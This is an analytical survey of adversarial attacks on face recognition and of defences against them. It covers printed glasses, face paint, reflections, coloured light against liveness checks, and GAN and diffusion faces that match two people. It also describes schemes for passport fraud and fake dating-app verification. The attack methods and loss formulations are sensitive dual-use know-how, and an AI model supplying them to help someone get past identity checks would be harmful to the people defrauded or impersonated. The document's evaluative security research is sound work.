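Three wearers are too few to show what a typical person would achieve. Both networks were also closed-set, and to dodge the smaller one, a wearer only had to look more like one of nine other people than like themselves. At the office door, the same wearer would have to push a similarity score below the threshold, which may be harder. The team did not test whether bystanders notice anything odd about the glasses, leaving that to later work.

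Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service that they had trained on the same ten people. They used image files instead of printed glasses, and worked without access to the model's gradients. They tried many colourings of the frames and used the names and scores that the service returned to adjust the colours towards those that worked better. All four impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the attacker and target. For dodging, randomly coloured glasses fooled the service immediately on several images.

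### Stickers, projected light and masks

Later teams put computed patterns on other objects, such as stickers, including one for the front of a hat. More recently, Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, trained a network to produce a patch for any attacker and victim in one pass, without a new search for each pair. In tests on standard photograph collections, the patched image matched the victim in about 27% of attempts against FaceNet. Their comparison lists 9.1% for adversarial glasses and 4.7% for the hat sticker. Sharif's glasses did far better in several trials above, which suggests that these rates depend heavily on the network under attack and on what counts as a success.

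Projectors can put a pattern on a face without printing. In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues projected computed light patterns onto faces. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, object that this method requires access to the model and a new computation for each attack. ProjAttacker (2025) projects a whole adversarial mask, but needs dedicated equipment and controlled lighting.

Unlike a flat sticker, a physical mask can also follow the shape of the face. AT3D (2023) uses a 3D morphable model, which describes a face with a modest set of numbers for its shape and surface. It searches over those numbers instead of over pixels, and the attacker prints the result as a mask. According to *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026), this method improves transfer to unknown networks and can also get past antispoofing, though the mask requires specialised printing and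 a precise fit.

### Paint

Borsukiewicz and colleagues wanted a dodging pattern that people could paint on their faces by hand. They used only stripes and chevrons, defined by width, angle and colours, so the pattern had no fine detail for the camera to lose. They adjusted these values by gradient descent to reduce the similarity between a painted face and other photographs of the same person, averaged over many faces so that one pattern could work for anyone.

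The team computed patterns on four networks and tested them on ten. They first used an image generator, GPT-5.2, to add the patterns to photographs of 32 people. They then painted the patterns on 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs in five poses at two distances. The table shows how often the ten networks, on average, recognised two photographs as the same person.

| Pattern | Added by the image generator | Painted on volunteers |
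|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99.5% |
| Random | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Computed stripes, limited colours | 69.3% | 82.8% |
| Computed chevrons, any colours | 26.2% | 80.2% |

The chevrons defeated recognition in about 74% of the generated comparisons but only 20% of the real ones. Random paint defeated it in 5% of the real comparisons, so computing the pattern raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points.

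Individual networks varied widely around the average. With the painted chevrons, one version of FaceNet missed 51% of genuine pairs, while IResNet100 missed 5%. The team attributes the resistance to larger network size and to transformers, a newer type of architecture. Size can't be the whole explanation, because IResNet18, the smallest network in the IResNet family, missed under 3%, the lowest rate of any network.

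Borsukiewicz and colleagues set each network's threshold on unpainted photographs of the same volunteers, taken in good, consistent light. Telling 20 people apart under those conditions is easy, so a painted face could look much less similar to those photographs and still match. Several volunteers reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones, but the team gives no count. Face ID also measures depth with infrared light, so its failures may have little to do with the colours they computed. They concede that covering the face would usually hide a person more simply and reliably.

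### A reflection in a pane of glass

*Ghost Attack* computes no pattern at all. It adapts Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion. The attacker stands behind an angled pane of glass, and a tablet below it displays another person's photograph. The camera sees the attacker through the glass together with a faint reflection of the photograph. If the glass reflects a fraction R of the light,

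captured image = (1 − R) × attacker + R × photograph

Fitzsimmons and Czajka estimated R at about 9%. When the tablet and the attacker are equally bright, the photograph supplies 9% of the light. When the tablet is ten times as bright, the attacker contributes 0.91 × 1 and the photograph 0.09 × 10, so each supplies about half the light.

The team tested five public face networks on 8,482 video frames, using photographs of 100 people on a laptop screen instead of live attackers. With thresholds set for a false match rate of 5%, ArcFace matched 32.75% of frames to somebody other than the person on the laptop, but only 6.7% to the intended victim. Most of the other false matches were to a third person. The highest rate of matches to the intended victim was 9.3%, against buffalo_l, and it fell to 7.3% at a false match rate of 1%.

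These thresholds are very lenient. At a false match rate of 5%, a face compared with 98 other people should match about five of them even without an attack. A match with some third person is therefore weak evidence that the reflection worked. A door system that allows one false match in a million comparisons would probably stop nearly all of the attacks.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka also claim that the attack evades liveness detection. Their three detectors accepted 79.5% to 94.5% of frames at full reflection, but they also accepted 89.75% to 95% without any reflection, when the camera was pointed at a photograph on a laptop, which a liveness detector should reject. Two of the three rejected more frames with the reflection than without it. The team argues that using living subjects would not change its conclusions, but this experiment gives no way to check that.

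### Coloured light, and what practitioners fear

Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, targeted liveness detection. In their AdvColor attack, the attacker shows the camera a printed photograph of the victim. The face matcher should accept the photograph because it shows the victim's face, so the hard part is passing liveness detection. The attacker does this by shining coloured light on the print.

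The search has three variables, the amounts of red, green and blue. It needs no gradients, only the detector's output of "live" or "spoof", and it averages over simulated changes of light and angle. The prints showed faces from a collection covering 50 people. Under ordinary light, an antispoofing network called CDCN++ accepted 7% of the prints. In the best arrangement of light and camera, it accepted 96%, and 88% passed the whole system, including checks of image quality and identity.

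Commercial products were much harder to fool. Two companies' antispoofing models accepted 10.6% and 3.2% of 500 photographs taken under random colours. The team could not tune the colours to those models, so a persistent attacker might do better. There is no comparison under plain white light, so the rates do not show how much the colour helped.

Cao and colleagues also surveyed 40 anonymous people who said they worked in industry. The survey covered two groups of attacks, those that keep every pixel change below a limit and those that may change the image visibly, for instance with patches or coloured light. 78% considered the visible attacks more harmful in the real world, and 98% considered them easier to carry out. All 40 said the cost of equipment mattered. Half said customers had already reported problems with visible attacks, but more than half warned against underestimating the subtle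 ones.

The result is plausible but weakly supported. The respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and the survey showed them the team's own attack and how well it performed. They gave opinions about harm rather than counts of incidents. Half said they had heard complaints from customers, which is closer to evidence, but a complaint about a "perceptible attack" could just mean that someone held a photograph up to a camera.

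### What people have used against deployed systems

Researchers have fooled commercial face services with computed changes to image files, as the attacks on Microsoft, Tencent and Face++ show. Criminals seem to have worked differently. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit organisation MITRE, includes both crimes and authorised tests:

| Case | Who did it | What the system received | Computed perturbation? |
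|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese local tax system, from 2018 | Two fraudsters | Purchased face photographs, animated and fed in through a hijacked phone camera | No |
| ID.me identity checks, 2020–2021 | One fraudster | Forged driving licences and selfies, both showing him in the same wig | No |
| Commercial face identification service, 2020 | MITRE's own testers | A printed pattern, computed on a substitute network | Yes |
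| Mobile identity checks, 2024 | Testers from iProov, a biometrics company | Live face-swapped video, fed in through a virtual camera | No |

The tax fraudsters used the accounts to issue false invoices and collected about $77 million. The man with the wigs filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefit in California and received at least $3.4 million. The face matcher correctly matched his selfie to the photo on the licence, but the name on the licence was false.

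Face swapping also differs from an adversarial perturbation because the software replaces the attacker's face in the video with the victim's, and the network correctly recognises the face it receives. A better embedding network would not stop this and might match the fake more reliably. The system must instead detect that the video did not come from a real camera pointed at a real person.

Of the four cases, only the MITRE test used a perturbation. It combined a substitute network with expectation over transformation, and the printed pattern caused the wrong match that the testers wanted, so the method can work outside the laboratory. The two main physical experiments of 2026 add little evidence of this. *Ghost Attack* used plain photographs against public networks, and the painted patterns were tested against a deployed product only when volunteers tried their own phones.

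### The dispute over gradients

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), by Apruzzese and colleagues, makes a general argument from this mismatch between research and crime. Attackers want results for as little effort and money as possible, and simple tricks usually deliver them. Researchers who assume a skilled opponent with access to a model's gradients may therefore be defending against the wrong person. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's team could not identify any real-world attacker who had computed gradients for an attack.

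*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already made a similar complaint. It questioned whether the usual research test, the share of altered images that a network still classifies correctly, is very informative about deployed vision systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the complaint for software that detects network intrusions.

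The argument is easy to believe for faces. The tax fraudsters could buy photographs, whereas a computed pattern would have required a substitute network, several rounds of printing and testing, and some luck with the lighting.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) gives a partial answer from malware detection, where an attacker can make random changes and keep whichever work best. The attacks on Face++ and the coloured-light experiment did much the same with faces. So a company could receive adversarial images even if it is right that nobody will compute gradients against its product. This shows only that such attacks are possible, not that criminals use them.

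The person who carries out an attack need not be the person who computes it. The chevrons were meant to suit any face, and the painters needed only five to ten minutes per pattern. Cao and colleagues found three colours that worked on many different prints, with between 24% and 87% passing the whole system depending on the colour and the angle. Someone could copy the chevrons or the colours from a published picture without understanding how they were computed. Once a liveness check stops most plain prints, computing a colour that gets them through may also be worth the effort.

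Copied attacks also have limits. In a test using image files, two of Cao and colleagues' colours fooled a second antispoofing network 31.6% and 10.5% of the time. The painted chevrons, the pattern that worked best on real faces, still left four out of five genuine pairs recognisable.

The lack of recorded cases is also stronger evidence for some attacks than for others that they haven't happened. Fraud leaves money missing, which gives investigators a reason to work out the method. In the two crimes above, they found animated photographs and a wig. Successful dodging may leave nothing to investigate, because if a street camera fails to recognise a wanted man in patterned glasses, the log looks the same as if he had never walked past.

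## Generative networks that produce adversarial faces, from 2017

A guard may notice glasses covered in coloured specks, and a passport clerk may notice strange noise in a photograph. From 2017, researchers tried to avoid this with generative networks, which produce new images that resemble the ones they trained on. The researchers wanted images that looked like normal glasses, a normal passport photograph, or the face of somebody who does not exist.

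### Two networks trained against each other

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN) in 2014. It has two parts. The generator produces images, and the discriminator gives each image a score for how real it looks. Training alternates between the two:

1. The generator produces a batch of images.
2. The discriminator scores these and a batch of real photographs. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights so that the real photographs score higher.
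3. Training then holds the discriminator fixed and adjusts the generator's weights so that the generator's images score higher.
4. The cycle starts again with a new batch.

The third step works much like the pixel attacks, except that it changes the generator instead of a single picture. Training makes these changes using the discriminator's gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the realism score.

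Early GANs often failed to train. If the discriminator separated real from generated images too easily, its gradient vanished or exploded, and the generator stopped improving. *AdvFaceGAN* (Huang, 2025) describes how later versions replaced the discriminator's real-or-fake classification with a smoother measure of the distance between the sets of real and generated images, and added a penalty to keep the gradient moderate.

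### Adding a face recogniser

A GAN trained only for realism produces faces that match nobody in particular. For an attack, the developer adds a face recognition network whose weights stay fixed. Let x be the source photograph, r the change that the generator proposes, and x′ = x + r the result. D is the discriminator's realism score, and S is the similarity between the altered face and the person to impersonate. In simplified form, the generator minimises

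L = −D(x′) + a · max(0, ‖r‖ − ε) + b · (1 − S(x′))

The first term falls as the picture looks more real to the discriminator. The second is zero while the total change is below a limit ε and grows above it, which keeps the result close to the source photograph. The third falls as the recogniser's score for the victim rises. The constants a and b weight the last two terms. For dodging, the third term would instead fall as the similarity to the person's own photographs falls.

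The terms conflict. Take three invented pictures that a generator might produce for the stranger at the office door, where the match threshold is 0.40:

| Picture | Realism penalty | Change penalty | Similarity to the employee | L with a = 1, b = 1 | L with a = 5, b = 1 | L with a = 1, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely altered | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.15 |
| Moderately altered | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 1.70 |
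| Almost the employee's face | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.15 | 1.15 |

With equal weights, the moderately altered picture has the lowest loss, and it opens the door while still looking like the stranger. If the weight on changes is five times as large, the barely altered picture has the lowest loss, but it doesn't open the door. If the weight on identity is three times as large instead, the best picture looks almost exactly like the employee. The discriminator doesn't prevent this, because the employee's face is realistic.

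This happens in practice. When Huang removed the limits on change, the trained generator simply replaced the source face with the victim's.

### From glasses to whole faces

Sharif and colleagues came to consider their printed eyeglass frames of 2016 too conspicuous, according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022). Their next attack, adversarial generative nets, dates from 2017 and appeared in its final form in 2019. The generator drew eyeglass frames, and the discriminator compared them with real ones. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), the training set was a large collection of images of real frames, and the loss had two versions, one that targeted a chosen victim and one that did not.

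The 2016 method had searched for a new pattern for each wearer. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the generator could produce glasses that did not depend on the attacker's face. The targets were two public networks, VGG-Face and OpenFace. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) reports that the team attacked them both with image files and physically.

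*AdvFaces* (Deb, Zhang and Jain, 2019) applied the idea to the face itself. Its generator makes faint changes to a photograph, mostly in the parts of the face that affect recognition, whereas the attacks it was compared with altered every pixel. It can be used for dodging or impersonation. In the paper's ArcFace examples, two photographs match if their similarity is above 0.28, a threshold with a false match rate of one in 1,000.

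AdvFaces used a single recogniser, FaceNet, in its loss, and Huang argues that this limited how well its faces transferred to other systems. He reran the method on 1,000 pairs of people from Labeled Faces in the Wild and submitted the resulting images to three commercial services. At the vendors' recommended thresholds for one false match in 10,000, impersonation succeeded in 21.6% of attempts on Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud service), 41.1% on Tencent and 60.0% on Face++. At one false match in 1,000, the rates rose to 45.6%, 59.2% and 79.9%.

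### McAfee's passport photograph

In 2020, the security company McAfee built a demonstration around airport passport gates. In its scenario, a man on a no-fly list has never submitted a passport photograph, and an accomplice with a clean record applies for a passport with a generated photograph. The picture is meant to look like the accomplice to the clerk who handles the application, but to match the man on the list when the gate's software checks it. A liveness check at the gate would not stop him, because he is a real person with his face uncovered.

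*Dopple-ganging up on Facial Recognition Systems* (Chick, 2020) describes six months of work on this problem. Jesse Chick, then an intern, and Steve Povolny, the head of the research team, used their own faces. They considered StyleGAN, which produces photorealistic portraits of invented people, but chose CycleGAN because StyleGAN's design would have been hard to combine with a face recogniser. CycleGAN translates pictures from one set into another, and IFSEC Insider, a trade publication, gives the example of turning zebras into horses. The network has two generators, one for each direction, and two discriminators.

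The team captured 1,500 stills of each man from live video, with varied expressions. They combined CycleGAN with InceptionResnetV1, an open reproduction of Google's FaceNet. In each round of training, the discriminators judged whether the generated faces looked real, and the recogniser compared them with both men. The team kept only the pictures that the recogniser assigned to the wrong man.

The first generated faces were barely recognisable as people. After dozens of passes through the training images, the faces mixed the features of both men. After a couple of hundred passes, some looked clean enough that the team thought they would pass as valid passport photographs. In a plot of the embeddings, generated pictures of one man lay in the same cluster as real pictures of the other.

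The live test used an ordinary webcam in place of the passport gate. Steve played the attacker and Jesse the accomplice. A third man, Sam, who had not been in the training images, served as a control.

| Photograph on file | Sam at the camera | Steve at the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph of Steve | No match | Match |
| Real photograph of Jesse | No match | No match |
| Generated photograph of Jesse | No match | Match |

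In the lower two rows, Steve matched the generated picture of Jesse but not a real one, and Sam matched neither.

The demonstration used a single pair of people, and the post gives no success rate. Testing one control person also doesn't establish whether the generated picture would match strangers in general. If it matched one stranger in ten, Sam would still have had a 90% chance of being turned away. The team measured the recogniser's accuracy at only about 95%, compared with the 99.63% published for FaceNet on Labeled Faces in the Wild.

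The larger weakness is that the team attacked an open model that it had built into its own training. Chick expects such attacks to transfer reliably to similar systems, but there is reason to doubt this because images made using FaceNet transferred worst among the 15 networks in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. The team never tried a real passport system, and Povolny told IFSEC Insider that they would have loved access to one. An insider able to copy a vendor's stored release candidate could train the generator against it without relying on transfer.

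Chick also concedes that a person would probably notice the difference between the accomplice and the attacker. That remark applies to an officer at the gate, who compares a traveller with the photograph on file. The clerk who accepts the application has a harder job, because the picture is meant to look like the applicant. Only the team judged whether the picture would get past that clerk.

### Morphs and face swaps

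The scheme resembles face morphing, an older passport fraud. A simple morph lines up two photographs and takes their weighted average, so the result looks somewhat like both people. Its embedding usually falls between theirs and, like the halfway point in the earlier example, can match both. Making a morph doesn't require a face recogniser. Chick mentions that German policy had recently disallowed morphed passport photographs explicitly.

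In a face swap, by contrast, people and software both see the victim.

| Technique | Whom a viewer sees | Whom the software matches | Does making it require a recogniser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morph | Somebody who resembles both people | Usually both | No |
| Face swap | The victim | The victim | No |
| Adversarial face | The source person, or an invented one | The chosen target | Yes, or at least its scores |

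The categories in the table overlap somewhat. Chick calls the CycleGAN method a more advanced kind of morphing, and the pictures it produced partway through training did blend the two men. If the limit on changes to an adversarial face is too loose, the result is a face swap, like the third picture in the invented example.

### One photograph that matches two people

Huang applies the passport scheme to office attendance machines, some of which let employees submit their own photographs. An employee submits a generated picture that the administrator accepts as showing that employee, and an outsider can then enter as the employee. The employee can still use the door normally. Huang calls the employee an insider, but the scheme requires no access beyond permission to submit a photograph, so the employee is an enrolled accomplice.

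The generated picture has to match both the employee and the outsider because a system may compare a new photograph with those already on file before accepting it. In Huang's illustration on Aliyun, the outsider's real face scored below 15% against three photographs of the employee. The generated picture scored 72%, 73% and 69% against the same three, all meeting the recommended upload threshold of 69%. A new photograph of the outsider then scored 70% against the generated picture, above the default search threshold of 67.87%.

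The article says in one passage that the generator starts from the attacker's photograph, but in another it treats the photograph as the employee's. The scheme makes sense only with the employee's photograph, because the administrator has to recognise the employee.

Huang adds two terms to the combined loss. One penalises damage to the picture's structure, measured by the structural similarity index. The other rewards similarity to the source person as well as the target. In a test on FaceNet, the second term cut the average similarity to the target from 56.1% to 53.4% but raised the similarity to the source from 38.7% to 47.8%. The share of pictures that matched both people rose from 30.4% to 42.3%.

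AdvFaceGAN also trains its generator with eight recognisers instead of one, so that a successful picture depends less on the quirks of any single network. A generator trained with FaceNet alone impersonated the target 69.5% of the time against MobileFace, which was not one of the eight. Training with four recognisers raised the rate to 91.4%. Using all eight and training longer raised it only to 92.3%.

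Huang then tested the commercial services at a false match rate of one in 10,000. The table compares AdvFaceGAN with two attacks that compute a separate gradient-based change for each picture. MI-FGSM takes repeated steps and carries part of each step's direction into the next. SiblingAttack also uses gradients from a network that recognises facial attributes.

| Service | Requirement | MI-FGSM | SiblingAttack | AdvFaceGAN |
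|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | Match the target | 36.7% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Aliyun | Match both people | 34.3% | 16.5% | 62.1% |
| Tencent | Match the target | 51.2% | 85.2% | 76.5% |
| Tencent | Match both people | 50.1% | 39.5% | 58.4% |
| Face++ | Match the target | 67.2% | 92.0% | 89.8% |
| Face++ | Match both people | 65.2% | 51.5% | 68.3% |

SiblingAttack beat AdvFaceGAN at plain impersonation on all three services. AdvFaceGAN led only when the picture had to match both people, which SiblingAttack and MI-FGSM were not designed to do. On Face++, its lead over MI-FGSM was small.

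The comparison is also uneven, because Huang computed the MI-FGSM pictures on ArcFace alone, while AdvFaceGAN trained on eight networks. AdvFaceGAN's advantage in transfer may therefore come more from the number of recognisers than from the GAN. The method worked poorly when the two people differed in gender or skin tone.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in much of image generation. During training, the developer adds random noise to pictures, and the network learns to predict that noise. To produce a new picture, the model starts from random noise and subtracts the noise it predicts in steps, often guided by a written description.

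In *Adv-TGD*, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) adapt Stable Diffusion, a public diffusion model, to impersonate a chosen person. They leave the model itself unchanged and train a small add-on for each pair of source and target. Each of the 65 training steps adds noise to the source face, removes it in a single pass, and feeds the resulting image to several face recognisers. A mask limits the edits to the face.

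Their loss again combines realism with identity, but the identity part is more elaborate. For a recogniser with threshold τ, and a safety margin Δ, the main term is

max(0, τ + Δ − S(x′))

This term becomes zero once the picture matches the target comfortably, so training gains nothing from pushing the similarity higher. Another term favours changes that move the embedding straight from the source towards the target. A third penalises similarity to the source, the opposite of what AdvFaceGAN does. Late in training, a weak term compares the face with a short text description that a vision-language model wrote from the target's photograph.

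The team took 1,000 source people from each of two photo collections and assigned each person one of five targets. They attacked four networks, using three others to guide each attack. The success rate averaged 85.9%, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier method. On FaceNet the rate was only 63.4%, lower than the earlier method's.

These rates would be lower at a secure door, where the match threshold would be stricter. Ahmadieh and Karimian set each threshold to allow one false match in 100, a hundred times the rate in Huang's commercial tests above. Even unaltered source photographs matched the target 4.3% of the time on average, and 13.6% in the worst case. The team also submitted 100 pairs from each collection to Face++, but reports only the confidence scores, without a threshold or a success rate.

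It is also unclear whom a viewer would see. As training proceeds, the jawline, eye shape and skin texture increasingly resemble the target's. If a viewer would also take the picture for the target, the method is closer to a face swap than to an adversarial attack. The paper reports a structural similarity of 0.981 to the original photograph, which suggests a barely visible change, but the untouched background probably raises this figure because the team measured it after pasting the face back into the original picture.

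### Finding a face without a search

All these methods refine a picture or a generator in many small steps. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, instead calculate the embedding they want directly and then convert it into a face.

Embeddings of length 1 lie on a sphere in, say, 512 dimensions. Kim and colleagues start from the conjecture that the embeddings of faces with a shared attribute, such as looking male, contain a smaller sphere that needs only about 100 directions to describe. As evidence, they found the main directions of variation among faces with one attribute and turned mixtures of those directions back into pictures, which kept the attribute. They conclude that the conjecture is true, though examples like these support it without proving it.

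Given a target's embedding, the attacker projects it onto the smaller sphere. This gives the nearest point that should also have the chosen attribute. With three numbers per face instead of 512, let the target be (0.48, 0.36, 0.80), and suppose male-looking faces use only the first two numbers. Dropping the third leaves (0.48, 0.36, 0), and scaling it back to length 1 gives (0.80, 0.60, 0). Its similarity to the target is

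0.48 × 0.80 + 0.36 × 0.60 = 0.60

At a threshold of 0.40, the new face matches the target although it may look like a different kind of person.

The same argument works in 512 dimensions. The squares of an embedding's d entries add up to 1, so each averages 1/d for a random embedding. If the smaller sphere has k directions, the projection keeps k of these squares, which add up to k/d on average. The similarity between the embedding and its projection is the square root of that sum, typically about

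√(k/d) = √(100/512) ≈ 0.44

Kim and colleagues write that many recognisers accept a match only if the angle between two embeddings is at most 70 degrees, a cosine similarity of at least about 0.34. A typical projection passes at that threshold but would fail at one above 0.44. A network trained to turn embeddings back into faces then produces the picture.

An attacker doesn't know the target's embedding in a commercial service, so Kim and colleagues ask the service to compare the target's photograph with 100 fixed reference faces. The 100 scores act roughly as coordinates, which the attacker can use with a separate public network. The attack is "non-adaptive" because the attacker can choose all 100 comparisons before seeing any scores.

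Kim and colleagues count this as a single query of 100 images. The method also needs scores for all 4,950 pairs of reference faces, to correct for similarities between them, though the attacker can reuse these scores for every later target. Without the correction, one success rate at Amazon's strictest setting fell from 13.7% to 0.4%.

These results are for Amazon's CompareFaces service on one collection of celebrity photographs. An attack counted as a success only if the face matched the target and an automatic classifier detected the chosen attribute.

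| Attribute of the generated face | No scores from Amazon, threshold 0.8 | 100 scores per target, threshold 0.8 | 100 scores per target, threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 23.8% | 94.2% | 14.6% |
| Female | 33.2% | 92.0% | 8.6% |
| White | 62.8% | 98.2% | 41.0% |
| Black | 22.2% | 99.2% | 40.8% |
| Asian | 35.6% | 98.8% | 24.6% |

The default threshold is 0.8, and Amazon recommends 0.99 for law enforcement. The stricter threshold stops most of the attacks, but far more still succeed than one would expect from ordinary false matches. Success also depended on which network produced the picture. On two other collections, one network succeeded in 86% to 94% of attempts at the default threshold, and another in 67% to 84%.

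Kim and colleagues then used their own selfies to make dating profile pictures of people who differed from them in obvious ways, such as gender. Bumble, Badoo and Tinder compare a live recording of the user with the profile picture, and accounts on all three received verification badges. Bumble and Badoo are known to use Amazon's service. The attack worked only partially on Tinder, whose supplier is unconfirmed. They give no count of attempts, but the test shows that a computed face can pass a deployed system with a live person in front of the camera. A romance fraudster could use the method to get a badge for a face that is not theirs.

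### What generative methods add to pixel attacks

Generative methods do not always make smaller changes. In Huang's tests, AdvFaceGAN and MI-FGSM had nearly the same peak signal-to-noise ratio, at 32.0 and 32.2 decibels. AdvFaceGAN preserved the picture's structure somewhat better, with a structural similarity of 94.0% against 89.5%. Huang claims that AdvFaceGAN's faces could pass an administrator's review, but he relies on these measures and his own example pictures and did not test the faces on an administrator. The least visible attack was C&W, a slow pixel method, at 46.7 decibels, but it almost never transferred, with success rates of 0% to 2.7% on the three commercial services.

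A wholly generated face avoids the problem of visible noise because there is no unaltered original to compare it with. A viewer can still notice that the picture shows a different person from the one at the camera, so the dating profiles depend on the check being automatic.

The methods also differ in cost and in the access they require:

| Method | Cost of a new face | Access to the target system |
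|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 0.16 seconds | None, if the picture transfers |
| SiblingAttack | 114 seconds | None, if the picture transfers |
| AdvFaceGAN | 0.25 seconds, after 134 hours of training | None, if the picture transfers |
| Adv-TGD | About 88 seconds on a data-centre processor | None, if the picture transfers |
| Non-adaptive generation | 100 comparisons, after 4,950 for set-up | Numerical scores |

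Huang measured the first three on a laptop, so the Adv-TGD time is not directly comparable. AdvFaceGAN is fast only after training, which takes about as long as making 4,200 pictures with SiblingAttack. This makes it the slow option for an attacker who wants one passport photograph, but it makes more sense for someone who plans to produce thousands of faces.

The non-adaptive method requires fewer comparisons per victim as the number of victims grows. It requires 5,050 for one victim but about 150 each for a hundred. Dong and colleagues' attack on Tencent used up to 10,000 queries per pair, but it did not need the scores that Kim and colleagues' method requires.

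## Defences against altered images, from 2018

A developer can train the embedding network to resist altered pictures, or add another program that cleans or rejects them before they reach the network. Both approaches have had some success in published tests, though often against attackers who did not know which defence they faced.

### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training shows the network altered photographs together with their correct labels. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* describes this as a minimisation over the weights of a maximisation over the changes:

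min over θ of E[ max over r in R of L(θ, x + r, y) ]

Here θ is the set of weights, x a training photograph, y its label and L the loss. R contains every change that the network should withstand, for instance all those of at most 8 brightness steps per value, and E is the average over the training photographs. For each batch, the developer

1. holds the weights fixed and uses projected gradient descent to find the allowed change that most raises the loss on each photograph;
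2. adds these changes to the photographs but keeps the correct labels;
3. adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs.

The next batch needs fresh attacks because the weights have changed. If each attack takes ten steps, training requires ten extra gradient calculations for every one that adjusts the weights, or about eleven times as much computation. The network also has to be considerably larger than one that handles only ordinary pictures.

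The cost in accuracy comes from the maximisation. Suppose two settings of the weights give these losses:

| Weights | Loss on unaltered photographs | Worst loss within the allowed changes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Ordinary training selects setting A, while adversarial training selects setting B, even though B does worse on the photographs that nearly all users will present. If networks rely on faint patterns that people ignore, B may use fewer of them than A.

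In principle, a small worst-case loss guarantees that no change in R fools the network, but gradient descent may miss the worst change. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes outside R, such as adding a pair of patterned glasses. The best network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* classified over 89% of handwritten digits correctly under the strongest attacks tried, but the equivalent network for small colour pictures classified only 46% correctly.

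Yang and colleagues compared nine defended face recognition networks. Some used adversarial training, and others transformed the input by JPEG compression, random resizing or reducing the number of brightness levels. Adversarial training resisted attacks best, but it lowered ordinary accuracy and required a lot of computation. In *FaceGuard*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) found that training FaceNet on one-step attacks lowered its accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild from 99.13% to 98.27%, which roughly doubled its error rate.

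### Faces that the network has never seen

The developer of an open-set face recogniser doesn't know who will enrol, so training can't include attacks aimed at those people.

Checking only the predicted labels also misses some successful attacks. Suppose two people in the training set have centres 90 degrees apart. An attack could turn an embedding 40 degrees from the first centre towards the second, and the classifier would still name the right person. At the office door, the stranger's similarity of 0.28 corresponds to an angle of 73.7 degrees from the employee's record, and the threshold of 0.40 corresponds to 66.4 degrees, so a turn of 7.3 degrees is enough to open the door. A network could therefore classify every training image correctly under attack and still be easy to fool.

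Shao, Perera and colleagues (2020) found in *Open-set Adversarial Defense* that defences trained on known classes do not generalise well to samples from unknown ones. Their recogniser had to detect pictures that belonged to none of the known classes, a different task from comparing two new faces, so the result is only indirect evidence about face comparison.

*Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization* (2019) works on the embeddings. During training, the method searches for changes that would bring a face's embedding too close to another person's, and penalises the network unless a margin remains between them. The face experiments distinguish attacks on labels from attacks on features. In a feature attack, the realistic kind for open-set systems, the attacker tries to bring an embedding within the match threshold of a target's. The experiments used only five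 target people, too few to show how well the method would protect an arbitrary employee.

### Cleaning and checking pictures

FaceGuard, the system that Deb and colleagues built, leaves the face recogniser alone. It trains three main networks together. A generator makes changes that stop FaceNet from recognising a person, a detector learns to tell the changed pictures from real ones, and a purifier learns to estimate the change and subtract it:

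cleaned picture = x′ − P(x′)

The generator receives random numbers along with each photograph, and its loss is lower when different numbers produce different changes, so the detector trains on a wide variety of alterations. In use, a picture that the detector classifies as normal goes straight to the recogniser, and a suspicious one goes through the purifier first.

Deb and colleagues tested FaceGuard on six dodging attacks against ArcFace, none of which they had used in training. Three were gradient-based: the one-step attack, projected gradient descent and DeepFool, which looks for a minimal change. The other three were AdvFaces; SemanticAdv, which edits facial attributes; and a method that slightly warps the face. The detector missed 46 of 54,984 altered faces, 44 of which had been warped, and wrongly flagged 28 of 9,164 real ones. False alarms matter less than in a system that rejects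 flagged images, because FaceGuard purifies them instead, which usually does little harm to a real face.

Earlier detectors often recognised only the attacks they were trained on. One trained on the three gradient attacks was 92% to 95% accurate on those but only 50% accurate on warped faces, which is no better than guessing because half the test pictures were unaltered.

The next table shows how often ArcFace, with and without a defence, accepted two photographs of the same person at a false match rate of one in 1,000. The last column averages the results over all six attacks.

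| Defence | Both pictures unaltered | One picture altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 34.3% |
| Adversarial training | 96.4% | 11.2% |
| Purification based on JPEG compression | 94.6% | 41.8% |
| NRP, an earlier purifier | 97.5% | 61.4% |
| FaceGuard | 99.8% | 77.5% |

FaceGuard did best, but face recognition still failed on 22.5% of the altered pictures. Deb and colleagues did not test impersonation, so the figures don't show whether the purifier would stop a stranger from being matched to an employee.

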